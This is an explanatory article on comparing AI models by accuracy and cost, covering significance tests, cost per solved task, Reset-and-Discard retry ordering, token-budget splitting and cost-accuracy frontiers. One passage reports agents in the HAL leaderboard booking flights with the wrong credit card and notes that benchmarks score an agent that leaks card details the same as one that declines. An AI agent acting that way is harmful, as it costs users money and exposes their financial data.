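Suppose two models attempt each of 30 questions eight times, and one gets six attempts right on every question while the other gets five. Their scores are 0.70 and 0.60, with uncertainties of 0.025 and 0.027, so z is 2.7 and the probability that the ranking is correct is 99.7%. Hariri and colleagues also recommend declaring no winner when the two models' intervals overlap. Here the 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.651 to 0.749 and from 0.547 to 0.653, so this simpler rule gives a tie. The z-score is the better guide because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear.

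In tests with 11 models and up to 80 attempts per question, the Bayesian ranking settled sooner than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. On one set of competition problems, it needed 44 attempts on average, compared with about 70 for the others. However, the correct ranking was defined as the one by average accuracy after 80 attempts, which favors a method that estimates average accuracy. Pass@8 rewards breadth, so it may order two models differently however many samples are taken, as with the narrow and broad models earlier.

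The Bayesian interval also takes the questions as given. It covers luck in the answers but not luck in the choice of questions. To include both, a tester can compare the models task by task, as Yang does. For each of m tasks, subtract one model's estimated pass@k from the other's. If the differences have mean D and standard deviation s, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

D ± 1.96 · s / √m.

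Suppose two models each make one attempt at 100 tasks. The first solves 60 and the second 54, with ten tasks solved only by the first and four only by the second. The difference in success rates, D, is 6 points, and the standard deviation of the per-task differences, s, is 0.37. The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −1 to +13 points, so the first model's lead could be due to chance. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval nearly twice as wide, from −8 to +20, because it ignores that the models mostly solved and failed the same tasks.

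When tasks come in related groups, the unit of analysis should be the group, so Kelly and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single questions. A claim that two curves cross needs wider intervals than a comparison at one k chosen in advance, because a difference could appear by chance at any of many values of k.

Adding problems usually narrows the interval faster than adding answers per problem. For one pair of models and a budget of about a million answers, Yang calculated that a test would detect the trained model's loss at large k 88% of the time with 128 answers per model on each of 4,000 problems, but 49% of the time with 512 answers per model on each of 1,000 problems.

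## Comparing models whose attempts cost different amounts

Two models allowed the same number of guesses can cost very different amounts to run. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and has a 20% chance of being right each time, while an expensive model costs $1.00 per attempt and has a 70% chance. With two attempts each, the cheap model solves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of tasks and the expensive one solves 1 − 0.3² = 91%. With $1.00 each, the cheap model gets ten attempts and solves 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%, while the expensive one gets one attempt and solves 70%.

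The second result assumes that the cheap model is equally likely to solve every task. If it instead has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its score on one attempt is still 20%, but ten attempts raise it only to about 50%. The expensive model then scores higher with equal money as well as with equal attempts. Price and one-attempt score are therefore not enough to tell which model solves more tasks for the same money.

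### What a solved task costs

Let c be the price of an attempt and p its chance of success. A model that keeps trying until it succeeds pays c for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started. Its expected cost E therefore satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

E = c/p.

This comes to $0.50 for the cheap model and $1.43 for the expensive one. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares models by this quantity, which it calls cost-of-pass. It is infinite for a task the model can't solve.

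With a limit of k attempts, the model always makes the first attempt, makes the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these up gives an expected spending of

c(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/p.

The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average spending per task. The uneven model is the cheap one that has no chance on half of the tasks.

| Guess budget | Cheap model | Uneven cheap model | Expensive model |
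|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20%, $0.10 | 20%, $0.10 | 70%, $1.00 |
| 2 | 36%, $0.18 | 32%, $0.18 | 91%, $1.30 |
| 5 | 67%, $0.34 | 46%, $0.37 | 99.8%, $1.43 |
| 10 | 89%, $0.45 | 50%, $0.62 | over 99.9%, $1.43 |
| No limit | 100%, $0.50 | 50%, unlimited | 100%, $1.43 |

With a dollar available per task, the cheap model costs only 45 cents per task on average, because it usually succeeds before the tenth attempt. Dividing the average cost per task by the success rate gives $0.50 in every row. For a model with the same p on every task, the limit changes how many tasks it solves but not the cost per solved task. The uneven model's cost per solved task rises with the limit, because attempts continue on tasks it will never solve. It is $0.50 with one attempt and $1.26 with ten, and with twelve or more it exceeds the expensive model's.

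To avoid infinite costs, Erol and colleagues assume a human expert can always step in. For each problem they take the lower of the model's c/p and the expert's fee, and average over the problems. If an expert charges $5 per task, the uneven model costs $0.25 on the half it can solve and $5 on the other half, or $2.63 on average. But this assumes the user knows in advance which tasks to send to the expert. A user who calls the expert only after ten failed attempts pays $3.14 on average.

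The paper's prices are now out of date, since its models are from 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer from OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much as one from Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the average cost, including the cost of the expert, was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. So a model with a high price per token can be the cheapest way to get a correct answer if cheaper models rarely succeed.

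### When wrong answers cost something

Ten attempts for a dollar give an 89% success rate only if a checker can recognize the right answer and the wrong ones do no harm. Without a checker, a user who takes the first answer is right 20% of the time with the cheap model and 70% with the expensive one. Erol and colleagues found that taking the most common of three or four answers, instead of the first, didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six test sets.

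Now suppose there is a checker, but each wrong answer costs w dollars. A model makes (1 − p)/p mistakes on average before it succeeds, so the expected cost of a solved task becomes

(c + (1 − p)w)/p.

The cheap model makes four mistakes per success, for a total of 0.50 + 4w. The expensive model makes three mistakes for every seven successes, for a total of about 1.43 + 0.43w. The two are equal at w = $0.26, and above that price the expensive model costs less. In general, if model 1 has the lower c/p and model 2 has the higher p, the ranking changes at

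w = (c₂p₁ − c₁p₂)/(p₂ − p₁).

The same threshold applies if a person has to check every answer, including the right ones, because each model produces exactly one right answer per solved task. At a wage of $30 an hour, 26 cents pays for 31 seconds of checking. If an answer takes longer than that to check, the model that costs ten times as much per attempt is cheaper to use.

Some mistakes cost far more than the time to check them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public leaderboard for AI agents called HAL, reports that agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. It points out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. If undoing a wrong booking costs $100, a successful booking costs about $400 with the cheap model and $44 with the expensive one. HAL doesn't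 include the cost of wrong answers, so users have to add it themselves.

Checker errors also hurt the cheap model more, because it submits many more wrong answers for each right one. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, 17% of the cheap model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 2% of the expensive model's.

### Sharing a budget across many tasks

Someone with $100 to fix 100 bugs can spend less than a dollar on each easy bug and more on the hard ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) measures performance in this situation with coverage@cost, the expected number of different tasks a model solves with a given total budget. The budget can be in attempts, tokens or dollars. Unlike pass@k, coverage@cost depends on how the user divides the attempts among the tasks.

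One way is to stay with each task until the model solves it, but the uneven cheap model would then get stuck on the first task it can't solve, after about one success on average. Meir and colleagues propose a method called Reset-and-Discard (ReD), in which the model tries every task once, drops the ones it has solved, and repeats the process with the rest.

Coverage under ReD follows directly from pass@k. After n rounds, every task has had n attempts or has dropped out with a success, so the model has solved about N × pass@n of the N tasks. A task gets a second attempt only if the first failed, a third only if the first two failed, and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

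N × [1 + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + … + (1 − pass@(n − 1))].

For the uneven model, pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are 20%, 32% and 39.2%. Three rounds on 100 tasks take 100 + 80 + 68 = 248 attempts, which cost $24.80 and solve about 39 tasks.

The method works because a failure is evidence that a task is hard. The uneven model has a 20% chance of solving a new task, but only 15% for one it has failed once and 11% for one it has failed twice. Meir and colleagues prove that trying the task with the fewest failures is best when attempts are independent and tasks vary in difficulty. If all tasks are equally hard, the order makes no difference.

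The benefit of ReD can be large. In many datasets, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α), with α below 1. If a model has an unlimited supply of such tasks and keeps attempting each one until it is solved, coverage grows only in proportion to the budget raised to the power α. Meir and colleagues estimate α = 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on the HumanEval programming problems, so doubling a large budget would raise coverage by only 27%, whereas under ReD it would double coverage.

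To test the method, they recorded up to 100 attempts per task and replayed them in different orders. The table shows the share of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B solved when the total number of attempts was one or three times the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | One per task: until solved | One per task: ReD | Three per task: until solved | Three per task: ReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.3% | 63.7% | 24.5% | 84.7% |
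| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33.6% | 81.3% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 10.4% | 46.5% | 30.3% | 76.1% |

On a fourth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, each attempt was a full run of a coding agent on a real software issue. Solving 10% of the 266 issues took 182 runs with ReD and 6,448 without it. Solving 25% took 922 runs with ReD and 16,165 without it.

These savings are so large partly because the alternative runs the agent up to 250 times on one issue before moving to the next, which few people would do. With ReD, the agent reached the 10% mark before it had tried every issue once, so the entire saving at that point came from not retrying issues.

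A fairer comparison would be with a user who gives up on a task after a few failures. Meir and colleagues include such a test, but the results look too low. Llama-3.3-70B solved 85.0% of HumanEval with one attempt per task under ReD, and they report 44.4% for a version that tries each task up to twice before moving on. Their own formula gives about 77% for that version, which would reduce ReD's advantage from 41 points to 8. The reported 44.4% would result from using both attempts even when the first succeeds.

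A comparison between models should also use ReD for both or for neither. The paper's main cost comparison uses ReD for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but not for the larger models. When both Llama models use ReD, the small one needs three attempts per task to reach 84.5%, about what the 70-billion-parameter model reaches with one. The small model's tokens cost about a tenth as much at the prices Meir and colleagues used. If the two models' prompts and answers are similar in length, the small model reaches that level at 25% to 30% of the larger model's cost. The larger model is still ahead at five attempts per task, by 96.0% to 88.2%.

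Meir and colleagues suggest using the small model first and sending only the tasks it doesn't solve to the larger one. In the worked example, an attempt by the uneven cheap model costs $0.10 and, if it succeeds, saves the $1.43 that the expensive model would need on average, so it is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 7%. That chance falls with each failure, from 20% to 15%, 11%, 7.1% and then 4.6%, so the user should switch after four failures. This solves every task at an average cost of $1.12, compared with $1.43 for the expensive model alone. The saving would be smaller if the cheap model solved mainly the tasks that the expensive model solves most easily.

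### One long run or ten short ones

A tester who gives every model the same number of tokens still has to decide whether to use them for one long run or several short ones. If a task takes 3 million tokens to solve, one run of 10 million can succeed, while ten runs of 1 million will all fail. If a task takes 500,000 tokens but the model often starts with the wrong approach, the ten shorter runs are better.

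McFadyen and colleagues examined this choice by reanalyzing the runs from their study of repeated submissions at the UK AI Security Institute. They divided a fixed total equally among 1, 2, 5 or 10 runs and counted a task as solved if any run found a right answer within its share. The table gives the averages for one and ten runs at the largest total tested, and the total at which ten runs begin to do better than one. (The paper shows the results for two and five runs only as curves.)

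| Benchmark | Largest total, in tokens | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

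In the first three benchmarks, models use tools and build on earlier steps, so a short run may end before making useful progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting tokens across ten runs helps only once each run has 2 to 3 million. In the last two benchmarks, models answer directly, and about 2,300 tokens per run are enough on HealthBench.

The large gains on these two benchmarks come partly from causes other than dividing the tokens differently. A single run usually stopped early because the model kept repeating its answer, so ten runs could use more tokens in total under the same limit. On HealthBench, ten runs also give the model more chances of a lucky grade. Grading errors matter less on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted wrong answers so rarely that these errors would add at most 5 points even with a hundred submissions, compared with the observed gain of 19.

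The gain on FrontierMath is only a third of one problem, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse there with ten runs than with one. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting, so a test made up of many short runs can make progress between model generations look smaller than it is.

### Attempts, tokens, dollars, computation or time

The cost of an attempt varies from task to task, even for one model. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalyzed results from HAL, including 34 agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of software issues. An attempt cost $4.38 on average for the 20 hardest issues and $2.59 for the 27 of medium difficulty. The agents solved fewer than 30% of the hardest issues, so each success on those cost more than $14.60 on average. They solved 30% to 70% of the medium ones, so each success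 there cost between $3.70 and $8.63. Using one price per attempt for all tasks, as in the worked example, therefore understates the cost of hard tasks.

Token counts reflect these differences in length, and they don't change when a company changes its prices. However, a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and providers charge more for it. In the tests by Kapoor and colleagues, a million tokens of input cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a million tokens of output cost $75 and $0.40. Opus 4.1 had one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and dollars on only one.

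Retail price is the natural unit for choosing a model because it is what users pay, but it can change suddenly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. If the expensive model in the worked example became 80% cheaper, an attempt would cost $0.20 and a solved task would cost $0.29 instead of $1.43. A dollar would buy five attempts, which would raise the success rate to 99.8%. The model would then overtake the cheap one even though its abilities hadn't improved.

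Caching makes prices harder to calculate. An agent sends much of the same conversation back to the model at every step, and providers usually charge less for text the model has already processed. Srinivasan and Menzies calculate the cost of a model call as

(I − R − W)·p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O,

where I is the total number of input tokens, R the number read from the cache, W the number written to it and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of that type of token. Suppose an agent uses a million input tokens, 900,000 of them from the cache, and writes 10,000 output tokens. At $3 per million for ordinary input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, it costs $0.72. Charging full price for all the input would give $3.15.

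Such mistakes occur in published results. HAL listed one run at $489.29 that should have cost $41.76, apparently because the software counted cached tokens twice. The listed costs for 16 runs of o3 were five times what they would be at current prices, because they were calculated before the price cut. Most records were sound, though, and the median ratio of listed to recalculated cost was 1.00 across 333 runs. If testers publish the number of tokens of each type, along with the prices and their date, others can correct these errors and update the costs.

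The price per token also doesn't show how much a model reasons before answering. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, and each level has its own c and p. More effort is worth its extra cost only if it improves results enough, and often it doesn't. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. A fair comparison therefore treats each setting as a separate model.

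Counting computation would remove the effect of companies' pricing decisions. But outsiders would need to know a model's size and the hardware it runs on, which companies often keep secret. Meir and colleagues estimate GPU time for ReD, but they assume the same processing speed for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so their estimates are useful for comparing ways of ordering the tasks but not for comparing the two models.

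Time matters most to someone waiting for an answer, but saving time can raise the price. If the cheap model's ten attempts run in parallel, they take about as long as one but cost the full dollar, because none can stop when another succeeds. If they run one after another and stop at the first success, they cost 45 cents on average but may take ten times as long. Measured times also depend on how busy the provider is. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timings may be unrepresentative, because they ran many tests at once and sometimes hit the providers' rate limits.

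### Plotting score against cost

Plotting score against cost avoids choosing a single budget. HAL and ARC Prize's leaderboard both plot systems this way. HAL also draws the Pareto frontier, which connects the systems that no other system beats on both cost and accuracy. In its 2025 results, the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

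The software around a model can matter as much as the model. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one agent program cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

HAL's frontier connects systems with straight lines because, as *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) explains, a user can reach any point on such a line by choosing between the two systems at random. In the worked example, sending half of the tasks to the cheap model and half to the expensive one, with one attempt each, gives 45% accuracy for $0.55 per task. With a reliable checker, allowing the cheap model ten attempts gives 89% for $0.45, which beats both the mixture and a single attempt by the expensive model. A plot with one point per model leaves out the results of retrying, so it can make cheap models look less useful than they are to users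 who can check the answers.

Small benchmarks also make the frontier look more certain than it is. Srinivasan and Menzies analyzed 48 issues from SWE-bench Verified Mini. The most accurate agent cost $170.78 for the whole set. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer, a difference of 14.6 percentage points. Their statistical test couldn't establish that the more accurate agent was really better.

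The test uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other doesn't. If one agent solves all m of these tasks, the probability of a result this lopsided between equally good agents is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. This is below 5% only when m is at least 6, so on 48 tasks no gap smaller than 12.5 percentage points can be significant. In practice each agent usually solves some tasks that the other misses, and a true gap would have to be about 21 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 steps from one agent on the frontier to the next more expensive one were too small to confirm. All four steps were significant on USACO, a programming benchmark with 307 tasks.

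An unconfirmed difference may still be real and worth paying for. If the measured difference is real, the more accurate agent's seven extra issues cost $136.62, or about $19.50 each. A company that would otherwise pay an engineer for several hours of work on each issue might reasonably choose that agent despite the uncertainty. A company with thousands of issues could first test both agents on more of them.

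Testing every candidate on every task is often unnecessary. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a procedure called successive halving, which gives all candidates a small budget, drops the worse half and repeats. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, testing all 34 configurations in full cost $5,399.89. With $353.62, successive halving had about an 80% chance of choosing an affordable agent that the test couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. That result assumes that the tester knows each attempt's cost in advance. Without that knowledge, the procedure's advantage over simpler ones shrank.
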